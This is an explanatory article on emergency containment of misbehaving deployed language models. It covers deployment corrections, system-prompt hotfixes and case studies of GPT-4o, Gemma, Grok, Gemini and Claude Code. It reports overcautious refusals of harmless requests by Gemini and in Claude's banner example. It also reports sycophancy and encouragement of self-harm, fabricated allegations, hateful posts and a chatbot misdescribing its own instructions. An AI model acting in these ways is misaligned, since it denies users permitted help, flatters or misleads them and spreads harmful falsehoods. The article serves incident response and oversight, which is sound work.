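# Emergency measures for containing a misbehaving language model in public use

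## What does it mean to contain a language model that is already in use?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, using patterns it learned in training on a very large body of writing. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots, search assistants and customer-service agents. Sometimes a model starts giving harmful, false or offensive replies. The lasting remedy is usually to retrain it or to repair the code or data that misdirected it, but either can take longer than the company can wait. So the company first takes a quicker measure, such as rewriting the model's standing instructions, blocking a topic, restoring an earlier version or switching the model off.

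Containment means limiting the harm from a failure while its cause is still in place. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, and one morning the chatbot starts quoting double the safe dose of a common painkiller. By ten o'clock the chain has set it to decline every question about doses and show a pharmacist's telephone number instead. Nobody yet knows why the doses were wrong. The model is still faulty, and an oddly worded question may still bring out the wrong number, but most of the harm has stopped. A full fix would remove the cause. The company that trained the model might retrain it, or the pharmacy might discover that its own software was feeding the model an outdated leaflet and replace it. Recovery comes when the pharmacy has tested the repaired chatbot and lets it answer dose questions again.

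Computer-security teams make much the same distinctions. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication then eliminates whatever would let the incident continue, such as malware or a software vulnerability. In recovery, staff restore normal operation and confirm that systems are working normally. Containment need not be temporary, since the guide allows for permanent measures as well as workarounds that must be removed within hours or that may stay for two weeks.

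Terms used for hacked computers can change meaning when applied to language models. Nelson and colleagues count disabling a breached account as eradication, because the stolen account is the intruder's way in. In *Deployment corrections*, a plan for incidents with advanced models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) count disabling an account as containment. Their example is a user who is designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Closing the account stops that user but leaves the model just as able to help others. They call the full fix "remediation" and warn that it may need extensive experiments and testing, partly to check that it has not broken something else.

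Containment measures affect only replies that the model has not yet given. In the same example, O'Brien and colleagues say that containment of the incident has failed if the user has already circulated the design, though the developer can still prevent a repeat by restricting access to a small approved group.

### The path of one message

A responder's options depend on which part of the system it controls. Up to four parties are involved. The developer trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model replies. A cloud reseller may host the model and sell access to it. The deployer, here the pharmacy, builds a product on top. A state has authority over all of them but usually doesn't control any of the system directly, so it acts by ordering one of the companies to act.

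When a customer types "how many of these can I take a day?" into the pharmacy's chat window, the system typically first checks who is asking and from where, though products differ in the order of the steps and some lack a few of them. Banning an account or geoblocking a country (refusing users who appear to be there) means editing a list. The pharmacy can ban its own customers. The developer or the reseller can cut off all of those customers at once by closing the pharmacy's account, but picking out one of them is harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can identify its paying users more easily than the people who use somebody else's application. A state's order to keep a service out of its territory would normally take effect at this first check too.

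The next measure is a rate limit, which caps how many messages a user or a business may send in a given time. Any company that passes these messages along can lower its own cap by changing a number.

The software then places the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually can't see, before the customer's question. Whoever wrote the prompt can rewrite it in minutes. The pharmacy mostly writes the prompt for its own website, while a developer writes the one for its own chatbot. An input filter may also check the question before the model receives it. The filter can be a list of forbidden words, which takes moments to extend, or a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise bad requests, which takes longer to change because it needs examples. The developer's filter covers everyone who reaches the model through the developer's service, and the pharmacy can add its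 own filter before that one.

The question now reaches one snapshot of the model, a fixed and dated version. The pharmacy's software specifies which snapshot it calls, and the pharmacy can switch to another as long as the developer or the reseller still hosts one. Repairing a snapshot is slower than switching, and only the developer can repair a closed model. Some partners that resell the model call the developer's servers, while others run it on their own, so a change on the developer's servers may not reach every copy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep a record of who hosts what, and to take particular care where a partner holds the weights.

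Before answering, the model may use tools, such as a web search or a look-up in the pharmacy's stock list. Whoever connected a tool can disconnect it, and the model then answers without it. An output filter checks the finished reply. O'Brien and colleagues want the filter to act automatically on the worst material, because the user would already have a pathogen design by the time a person looked at it.

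Last, the reply appears on a surface, which may be a website, an app, a social network, or a programming interface (API) through which other software calls the model. The owner of a surface can close it quickly. The pharmacy can hide its chat window, for example, but that doesn't protect the other businesses that use the same model. Generally along the path, the deployer can often act first but only for its own product, while the developer can change what everyone gets but may break products that were working.

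For that reason, some of the useful work comes before the emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers use contracts that let them restrict a model, and agree with safety-critical customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In computer security, Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising cloud and internet providers in advance to contain certain attacks without waiting for instructions.

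### Five classes of correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five classes, which they call deployment corrections. The right-hand column below, which is not from their paper, matches each class to the path just described.

| Class | Measures in the paper include | Where on the path |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking particular people or groups; keeping access only for an approved list | Account and region checks |
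| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on the model's calls to other software, on users, or on the number of applications | Mostly the rate limit |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters; a shorter memory of the conversation; forced resets; no further training by customers | Filters and the model's settings |
| Use-case restrictions | A ban on high-stakes applications; a narrower model for one task; limits on tools | Usage rules, model choice, tools |
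| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model; no return before an independent review | The model itself |

They expect developers to combine these measures. In one of their scenarios, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts, discovers that people are using the extra capacity for a campaign against a small country's government, and restores the lower cap for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. The company lifts the lower cap several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions.

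The scenario is invented, as are the paper's other two. *Deployment corrections* proposes measures modelled on cybersecurity practice but does not test whether any of them works. It addresses catastrophes on the scale of millions of deaths, so its advice on when to act may not suit a chatbot that insults customers. It is still useful as a checklist, with some gaps. It omits rewriting the system prompt, although few changes are quicker. It mentions rollback, the replacement of a faulty version with an earlier one, mainly as a fallback for customers who cannot do without service. One measure it lists, removing a dangerous capability by further training, would be a full fix if it succeeded. According to the paper, it may not always succeed, because training on human ratings of replies, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous output but leaves the capability intact.

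### Copies that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that users access the model on someone else's server. Many developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. O'Brien and colleagues leave these out of their plan because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for such models.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer hosting a model can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but that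 anyone running the model can trivially disable them. The developer also cannot guarantee that users will adopt a corrected version, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from one site alone.

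A developer that has released a model's weights can still make the model harder to get by no longer offering them, although existing copies keep working. A fingerprint built into the model can also help trace modified copies to their source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such signals as harder to sustain in open weights than in a hosted model. Each business that runs a copy controls nearly the whole path between the model and its users, so it can contain a failure for them, but no single party can do so for everyone. Some users prefer this arrangement because a business with its own copy keeps its product even if the developer decides to withdraw the model.

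Google partly withdrew Gemma, its family of small open-weight models, in late 2025 after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented criminal allegations against her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma produced links to news articles that did not exist. On 31 October Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Gemma stayed available through the API. VentureBeat reported that Google said non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use the company had never intended. AI Studio already required users to attest that they were developers, but this evidently had not kept others out.

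Google told Senator Marsha Blackburn that invented facts are a technical problem common to all language models, and that small open models are tools for developers to adapt, not factual assistants, according to Axios in *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). Blackburn objected in a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She argued that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". She added that Gemini, Google's main commercial model, did not invent allegations when given the same question, so the harm was avoidable.

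Blackburn is a party to the dispute, and her figure of 200 million people who had downloaded Gemma is probably a count of downloads, which can include many by the same person. But she was right on the main point, that removing Gemma from AI Studio could not affect the copies people had already downloaded. The removal closed only one way of using the model, though it was the one where a layperson was most likely to mistake an invented article for a real one. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker. It suggests that Google could offer a system that handled the question better, but it does not show whether the difference came from the model's training or from filters around it, and filters would not have restricted anyone who had downloaded Gemma.

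The number of copies has kept growing. Google's *Gemma 4*, the launch page for the next generation, reports more than 400 million downloads and over 100,000 variants for the family since it began, but not the figures for the version that Google removed. The Next Web (2026) dates that launch to 2 April 2026, with the larger new models available in AI Studio. At some point, users on Google's forum reported in the thread *Gemma 3 API not working* that the older generation had stopped responding through the API as well. Their posts do not connect this with the senator's complaint, and it would not have affected downloaded copies.

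### Six properties of a containment measure

Google's removal of Gemma did well in some respects and badly in others, so it is more useful to assess its speed, coverage and precision separately than to ask whether it "worked". Speed is how quickly a measure reaches users once someone has decided on it. Coverage is the share of the harmful output that it stops across every surface and copy, and Google's removal was weak here. Precision is how well a measure spares harmless use. The removal was imprecise on AI Studio, where it shut out developers with ordinary projects along with everyone asking about senators.

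Reversibility is how easily the responder can undo the measure if it proves mistaken or unnecessary. A hosted model that was taken offline can be restored the next day, unless it was destroyed. Disruption is the harm to people who did nothing wrong. Developers using Gemma in AI Studio may have faced it, since Google did not tell VentureBeat whether their existing projects would survive. The last property, new failures, covers faults that the measure itself introduces, such as when a hastily written filter blocks questions about a safe dose along with the dangerous ones. Improving one of the six properties often worsens another, and how much of this a responder should accept depends on how bad the original replies were.

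## What can a changed system prompt fix in an emergency?

A language model does not retain instructions between requests, so each time a user sends a message, the software normally gives the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message as one text to continue. If a pharmacy adds the line "Do not state doses; give the pharmacist's number" to its chatbot's system prompt, the next new conversation will contain it. The model does not need to be retrained. If the line turns out to be a mistake, the pharmacy can delete it and the old behaviour returns.

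Because changing a system prompt is quick, a developer may do it while preparing a slower fix. OpenAI changed its prompt late on a Sunday in April 2025 to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day, according to the company's account, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

A line added to a system prompt applies to every product that shares that prompt, but to no others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses one core prompt for Claude's website and mobile apps. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, according to *System Prompts*, the company's published record of these texts. Each business that uses the API would have to hear about the problem and add the line to its own prompt.

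A system prompt can improve safety. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in the website's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations, compared with the API without a system prompt. Anthropic was, however, testing its own product. The effect also depends on the model. *One Battle After Another*, a 2025 benchmark of instruction-following over many turns, removed the system prompt from 50 sample conversations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined the most, while Meta's Llama 4 did about 2% better on a measure of robustness.

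### Why the old behaviour keeps coming back

A model writes its reply one fragment of text at a time. Its weights give every possible next fragment a probability, which depends on all the text so far. A new line in the prompt shifts those probabilities but does not change the weights that made the bad reply likely. If the pharmacy's line cut wrong doses from one reply in ten to one in two hundred, a chatbot that handles 2,000 dose questions a day would still give ten wrong doses a day. That failure rate might be tolerable if the fault were only an irritating tone.

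*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that models often fail to follow a system prompt even when nothing in the conversation conflicts with it. Newer models still have trouble. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that accept images as well as text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared the best overall score for adherence to the system message, at 36.2%. The best open-weight score was 16.6%, and it fell to 3.6% in the "misaligned" cases, where the user's instructions conflicted with the system message. Among the open Qwen3-VL models, the largest did worst in those cases, which the paper attributes to its greater readiness to follow the user.

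That matters in an emergency because models give some harmful replies precisely when a user asks for them. In the same experiment, adding a system message also lowered accuracy on the underlying tasks by 30% to 70% in every model, with Claude Opus 4.7 dropping from 83.1 to 52.4. The benchmark was designed to be demanding, so these figures do not predict how often a model would obey one simple hotfix or how much accuracy it would lose.

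Adding instructions can also make a model worse at following the existing ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing short essays about harmless topics while following between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as an exact first word or a ban on exclamation marks. A program checked all 4,800 essays. With 80 rules, no model produced an essay that followed them all. Some of this is expected from the number of rules alone, since a model that followed each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only about 9% of essays. But the paper reports the same collapse when counting only five rules that appeared in every test. Those five stayed the same, so the additional rules probably made them harder to follow.

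Engineers usually add a hotfix to a prompt that is already long. In *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions*, Drew Breunig (2025) put the prompt for Claude 4 at about 23,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A new line may therefore have less effect than it did when an engineer tried it alone, and it may unintentionally weaken older lines.

The effect of a changed system prompt can also fade within a single conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an earlier study that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds. A common explanation involves attention, the calculation a model uses to weigh each earlier part of the text. As the conversation grows, the instructions at the top make up a smaller share of that text and tend to receive less weight.

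*DIAL* (2026), a paper about steering a model towards a chosen concept, shows how quickly a model can stop following an instruction. One version of the model was trained to follow a short line naming the concept. When the line appeared only in the first turn of a ten-turn conversation, the model lost the concept from the second turn, even after extra training on long texts. Its overall score at the tenth turn was 0.12. The model was specially trained and the line was not an ordinary system prompt, so an emergency change to a system prompt may last longer.

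Researchers disagree about whether the fading continues indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift as random movement within limits rather than steady decay. On that view, a hotfix would lose some of its effect and then stay roughly stable. Anthropic warns in its *system prompts* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two models from autumn 2025, that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". To counter this, Anthropic can add a reminder to the end of a user's message, next to the newest text.

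Prohibitions have their own difficulty, because a line that forbids a subject has to name it. If someone asks a model for the capital of France and forbids the word "Paris", the model will often answer "Paris" anyway, according to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026). The researchers found that the ban lowered the probability of the forbidden word when the model complied, but much less, or not at all, when it failed. They do not claim that every model behaves this way.

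Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, inserted other text between a prohibition and the model's reply. The forbidden idea came back more strongly when that text was longer or related in meaning, while repetition helped to suppress it. They traced part of the effect to some middle layers of the model, which amplified the forbidden word after earlier layers had suppressed it. These tests concern particular words and ideas, so they may exaggerate the risk for a general rule about tone. Still, a responder would do well to describe the behaviour it wants, such as "give the pharmacist's number", and avoid listing the phrases it wants to prevent.

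### Hotfix lines in published prompts

Most emergency changes to prompts leave no public record. However, Anthropic has published the core prompts of its chat products since August 2024 (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024), so readers can compare individual lines across versions. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison compares such prompts to warning signs, because each instruction is a clue to something the model used to do.

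One such line addressed language models' notorious trouble counting the letters in a word. The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in November 2024 told the model to number each letter or word while counting. The company kept a reworded version for Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, along with lines against clichés in poetry and careless answers to familiar puzzles. It dropped all three from the prompt for Sonnet 4 that May. Breunig asked the new model how many Rs there are in "strawberry", which earlier models had got wrong, and it answered correctly without the instruction. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the correction into training. One question is weak evidence for that, but the sequence of prompts is consistent with a full fix replacing a temporary one.

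A new line in the same May prompt told Claude never to open a reply by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating, and ended, "It skips the flattery and responds directly." Breunig believes that Anthropic was reacting to the GPT-4o episode, which had happened about a month earlier, too late to address through new training. Anthropic has not confirmed this. On 31 July Anthropic updated the prompt again without changing the model. It kept the line and added two paragraphs, one telling Claude to examine dubious theories critically instead of automatically praising them, and the other about users who may be losing touch with reality. The additions suggest that banning complimentary openings had not been enough. By the autumn, the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 omitted the line on openings and the paragraph on dubious theories but kept the one on losing touch with reality.

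A hotfix that one model no longer needs may be needed again for a later one. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped the rule for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, presumably because the new model no longer overused them, as Willison (2026) suggests in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. By September the rule was in the prompt for another model, Claude Fable 5.1.

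Some lines in a system prompt correct factual errors. Opus 4.6's prompt had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model otherwise tended to deny it. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data. Willison's collection of posts on system prompts includes a 2026 notice telling Claude that Anthropic had suspended two models that June, after Claude's training data ended. A prompt suits this kind of repair because it can supply the information the model lacks.

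xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, began publishing its prompts in May 2025 after an employee made an unauthorised change to one, as Neowin reported in *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). That July it used a prompt change to deal with two faults in Grok 4. Asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Asked for its opinion, it searched for the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner. xAI changed the prompt and published the new text, in which Willison singled out a line requiring answers to "stem from your independent analysis". The meme was still on the web, so the hotfix depended on the model ignoring what a search might find.

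Neither company publishes a complete record of its system prompts. xAI blamed an earlier run of antisemitic replies partly on a sentence that does not appear in its published history, and Willison criticised the company for updating that history by hand. Anthropic leaves out blocks of instructions that it adds for particular tools. Its rules for ending abusive conversations disappeared from the published prompt for Fable 5.1, but Willison (2026) found that the model could still describe them, as reported in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. Instructions that disappear from a published prompt may therefore only have moved to an unpublished block.

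The prompt for Fable 5.1 also shows how widely a rule can apply. Anthropic added a ban on reproducing song lyrics and drawing known characters, days after news that two music publishers were suing it. It illustrated the rule with a parent's request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample answer that declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison typed in the parent's request and received almost the same answer, including the axolotl. A specific example can evidently have a strong effect, here on a request that most parents would consider harmless.

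### One instruction against flattery

Suppose a chatbot that advises people starting small businesses begins calling every plan brilliant after an update. An employee adds one line to the system prompt: "Never compliment users or their ideas."

The line would probably stop the most obvious replies. A man who asks about opening a café would no longer read "What a visionary idea!" before the answer. Stock phrases at the start of a reply are easy to prevent, although a few would still get through, and more might appear late in a long conversation.

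An instruction against praise would not prevent flattery that contains no compliment. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he will put his whole pension into a café on a street where three others have just closed. Agreement is a greater danger to him than praise, and the instruction doesn't cover it. The chatbot could obey and still encourage him to take the risk by replying with a cheerful ten-step plan for the opening. If it did mention the closures, it might back down when he said he had a good feeling about the street.

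The line could also suppress encouragement that a user has earned. Suppose a woman made the same mistake in three drafts of her budget, corrected it in the fourth, and now asks whether the budget is right. She needs to hear that it is, and that her new treatment of tax is sound. A model that avoids anything resembling praise might list trivial objections instead, and she might then change a budget that was already right.

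The employee could try again: "Begin with the answer. State the most serious weakness in a plan, if it has one, and state plainly what is sound." This version covers agreement, leaves room for deserved praise and does not name the forbidden behaviour. But it requires the model to judge business plans, which it may do badly, and may lead it to invent a weakness. Anthropic's line of May 2025 was narrower than either version because it restricted only the opening of a reply. Claude could still praise good work later in the reply or agree with a bad idea.

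## Why do emergency patches sometimes cause the next incident?

A patch is a quick correction to a product that people are already using. Like any change, it can introduce a new fault, and the speed that makes it useful leaves less time to notice one. The ban on compliments for the business chatbot would have had this problem on a small scale. Grok offers larger examples. xAI changed its instructions repeatedly during 2025, and several of the changes went badly wrong. Not all of them were patches, and neither were all the changes behind the best-known failures at other companies.

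### Two unreviewed edits to Grok

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, users shared screenshots in which it said that Elon Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the responses a terrible failure and said the company had patched the problem.

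Soon afterwards an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. The employee thought it would help and didn't ask for approval. Grok had been telling some people that Musk "spreads lies", so the employee was probably trying to stop embarrassing answers. Users discovered the line, and xAI removed it. A second reader might have pointed out that hiding criticism of Musk would look bad for a chatbot he advertised as "maximally truth-seeking". Babuschkin told Nolan's readers, in effect, that the system had worked because users could inspect the prompt and had caught the mistake, but they caught it only after the line had gone live.

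At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence, into unrelated replies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer about attacks on white farmers that did not mention baseball. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

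The company then said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual code review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for cases that automated systems missed.

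xAI gave no name, no text of the change and no explanation of how it had escaped review, as VentureBeat noted. Grok itself told users that its prompt had ordered it to accept the genocide story as real, but a chatbot can invent facts about its own instructions as easily as about anything else, a caution that *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* also makes. When someone later asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed, it expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million, and xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. If that is right, an edit about one country affected answers about another country's history, and a test that asked only about South Africa would have missed it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether it is right.

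### The posts of 8 July

Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Around that time, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt, directing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them. Czopek dates these edits to the holiday weekend. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, dates them to Monday 7 July.

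On 8 July Grok posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept appearing in extreme leftist activism. It named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references were in replies to users who had not asked for them. xAI disabled the bot on X that afternoon, Pacific time.

Late that Friday, xAI posted an explanation that blamed text other than the instructions outsiders had been reading. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. xAI said that at about 11 PM Pacific on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had added deprecated instructions, which the company had stopped using. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

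Old instructions can return in this way because software usually assembles a prompt from several pieces each time a message arrives. An unused piece may remain in the code, and a later change can start including it again. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot once recommended a particular cough syrup for a winter campaign, and an engineer switched the campaign off without deleting its text. A year later, another engineer changes how the software chooses seasonal greetings, without editing the prompt itself, and the chatbot starts recommending the syrup again, though the manufacturer has since recalled it.

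xAI used ablation (removing parts of a system and checking what changes) to find the lines responsible, and it blamed three. One described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put matching the earlier posts in a hateful thread ahead of refusing to join in. Musk had similarly said on 9 July that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts, although that does not easily explain the unsolicited replies.

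Outside observers put more weight on the deliberate edits. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people", and that pushing Grok toward political incorrectness would produce a great deal of it. He also pointed to Grok's training, which drew partly on posts from X. But xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model.

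The timing slightly supports xAI's explanation because, according to the reports, the antisemitic posts came after the code change and not in the days before it. But if Hansen's date for the deliberate edits is right, the two changes came within a day of each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted a reply calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental" as a sign of Grok's new slant, but the article appeared about nine hours after the code change, so the reply could have come from either change. According to The Decoder, the outdated instructions also encouraged politically incorrect statements and distrust of the media, as the new edits did.

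Similar lines make an ablation harder to interpret. If either of two lines is enough to cause a fault, removing only one changes nothing, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. xAI reported the conclusions of its experiments but did not say whether the deliberate edits were in the prompt when it ran them. It also reversed some of those edits, though perhaps only as a precaution. So it remains unverified whether either set of lines, old or new, would have produced the posts alone. xAI did not explain why the update included the old text or say whether anyone had tested the update before release.

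The controls that xAI had promised in May did not prevent the incident. Readers of the prompt on GitHub could not see text that other code added to it later. The review rule covered employees' edits to the prompt, but the July update changed code elsewhere. xAI had also promised a monitoring team. The company said it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately began to investigate, but the bot kept posting until mid-afternoon.

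xAI deleted the old lines and ran simulations of the threads that had set Grok off. The "MechaHitler" meme that Grok 4 picked up a week later, as Willison (2025) recorded, came from the incident itself and not from the repair.

### Gemini's pictures of people

A correction can also work in the cases its designers had in mind and cause trouble in others. In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. Image generators sometimes draw people of only one ethnicity when the user has not specified any, so Google tuned the feature to show a range when someone asked for, say, football players or a person walking a dog.

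The tuning also affected requests where variety was wrong. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the request describes, and that Google's tuning had failed to account for such cases. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests altogether.

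This is overcorrection. Google had a real fault to prevent, but its remedy wasn't limited to open-ended requests. A team that tests such a remedy only on the original complaint will get encouraging results, since pictures of football players will be more varied. To find the error, the team also needs to test requests that the remedy should not change.

Google disabled the generation of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Users could still chat with Gemini and request other pictures. On 28 August Google announced that the generation of people would return over the following days with a new image model, Imagen 3, first in an early version for paying users writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output.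 The new version still declined to draw photorealistic identifiable individuals or minors. Google had switched the function off about three weeks after launch, then took about six months to prepare a version it was willing to release.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a milder series of failures in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude models. The company's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes in unusual detail how several reasonable changes combined to make the product worse.

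On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, after some users complained that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium but responded much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining that they could raise the setting, but most left it at medium, and on 7 April the company went back to the higher default.

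Another change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model therefore kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing the change.

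On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April and said that it had hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes.

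Combinations of prompt changes are hard to test. If ten lines in a prompt can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible prompts, and testing each line alone covers only ten of them. Most lines will not affect one another, so engineers don't need to test all 1,024, but they may not know in advance which lines interact. Releasing changes on different dates also makes faults harder to diagnose. The three faults in Claude Code affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback.

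Training changes can interact as well. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several training changes had combined to cause the problem, including a change in how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models gradually began to mention goblins and gremlins more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour, and that this habit, unlike most faults, did not point back to one specific change.

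### Which of these incidents began with a patch?

For a responder deciding whether to patch, it matters whether the original change was a response to a live fault or part of ordinary product work. The classification below is a judgement based on the companies' accounts and press reports, and for Grok in particular it could change if xAI published more details.

| Incident | Purpose of the change | Kind of change |
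|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Probably to stop embarrassing answers | Patch, without approval |
| Grok brings up "white genocide", May 2025 | Unknown | Unauthorised edit, possibly not a correction at all |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Deliberate edits against supposed media bias; the purpose of the code update is unknown | Mixed |
| Gemini's inaccurate pictures, February 2024 | To avoid a known weakness of image generators | Ordinary precaution in a new feature |
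| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | General improvement | Ordinary update |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, March 2026 | To stop apparent freezing | Patch for a nuisance |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning and word limits, spring 2026 | Lower costs and shorter replies | Ordinary changes |

Only two of these are patches in a fairly strict sense, and neither caused the worst harm. xAI removed the February line soon after users pointed it out, and Claude Code users could raise the reasoning setting by hand. The antisemitic posts, the most harmful of the Grok incidents, followed a deliberate change in editorial policy and a code update whose purpose nobody outside xAI knows, so they are not proof that hotfixes are dangerous.

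An emergency patch can overcorrect, revive old text or interact with other lines in the same ways as a planned change, and the engineer has less time to look for these problems. Patches therefore probably fail more often than planned changes, but we cannot tell how much more often from the seven incidents that became public, because they leave out the patches that worked and that nobody outside the company noticed.

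### Patching at once or testing first

The case for patching immediately is that the original fault keeps doing harm during the tests. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives ten wrong doses an hour and testing a patch would take three hours. Waiting would allow about 30 more wrong doses. If the untested patch has a one in ten chance of introducing a new fault, and that fault would produce 100 wrong answers before anyone noticed, skipping the tests would add ten wrong answers on average, so the pharmacy should patch at once. If the new fault would go unnoticed for longer and produce 500 wrong answers, the average rises to 50, and testing first is better, at least if the tests would catch the fault.

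A responder will seldom know these numbers, but the example shows what to estimate. Much depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad patch. Users caught the February edit to Grok because they could inspect the prompt that contained it. Grok's revived instructions stayed live for 16 hours, and Anthropic took more than a month to restore Claude Code's reasoning setting, even though users complained soon after it changed.

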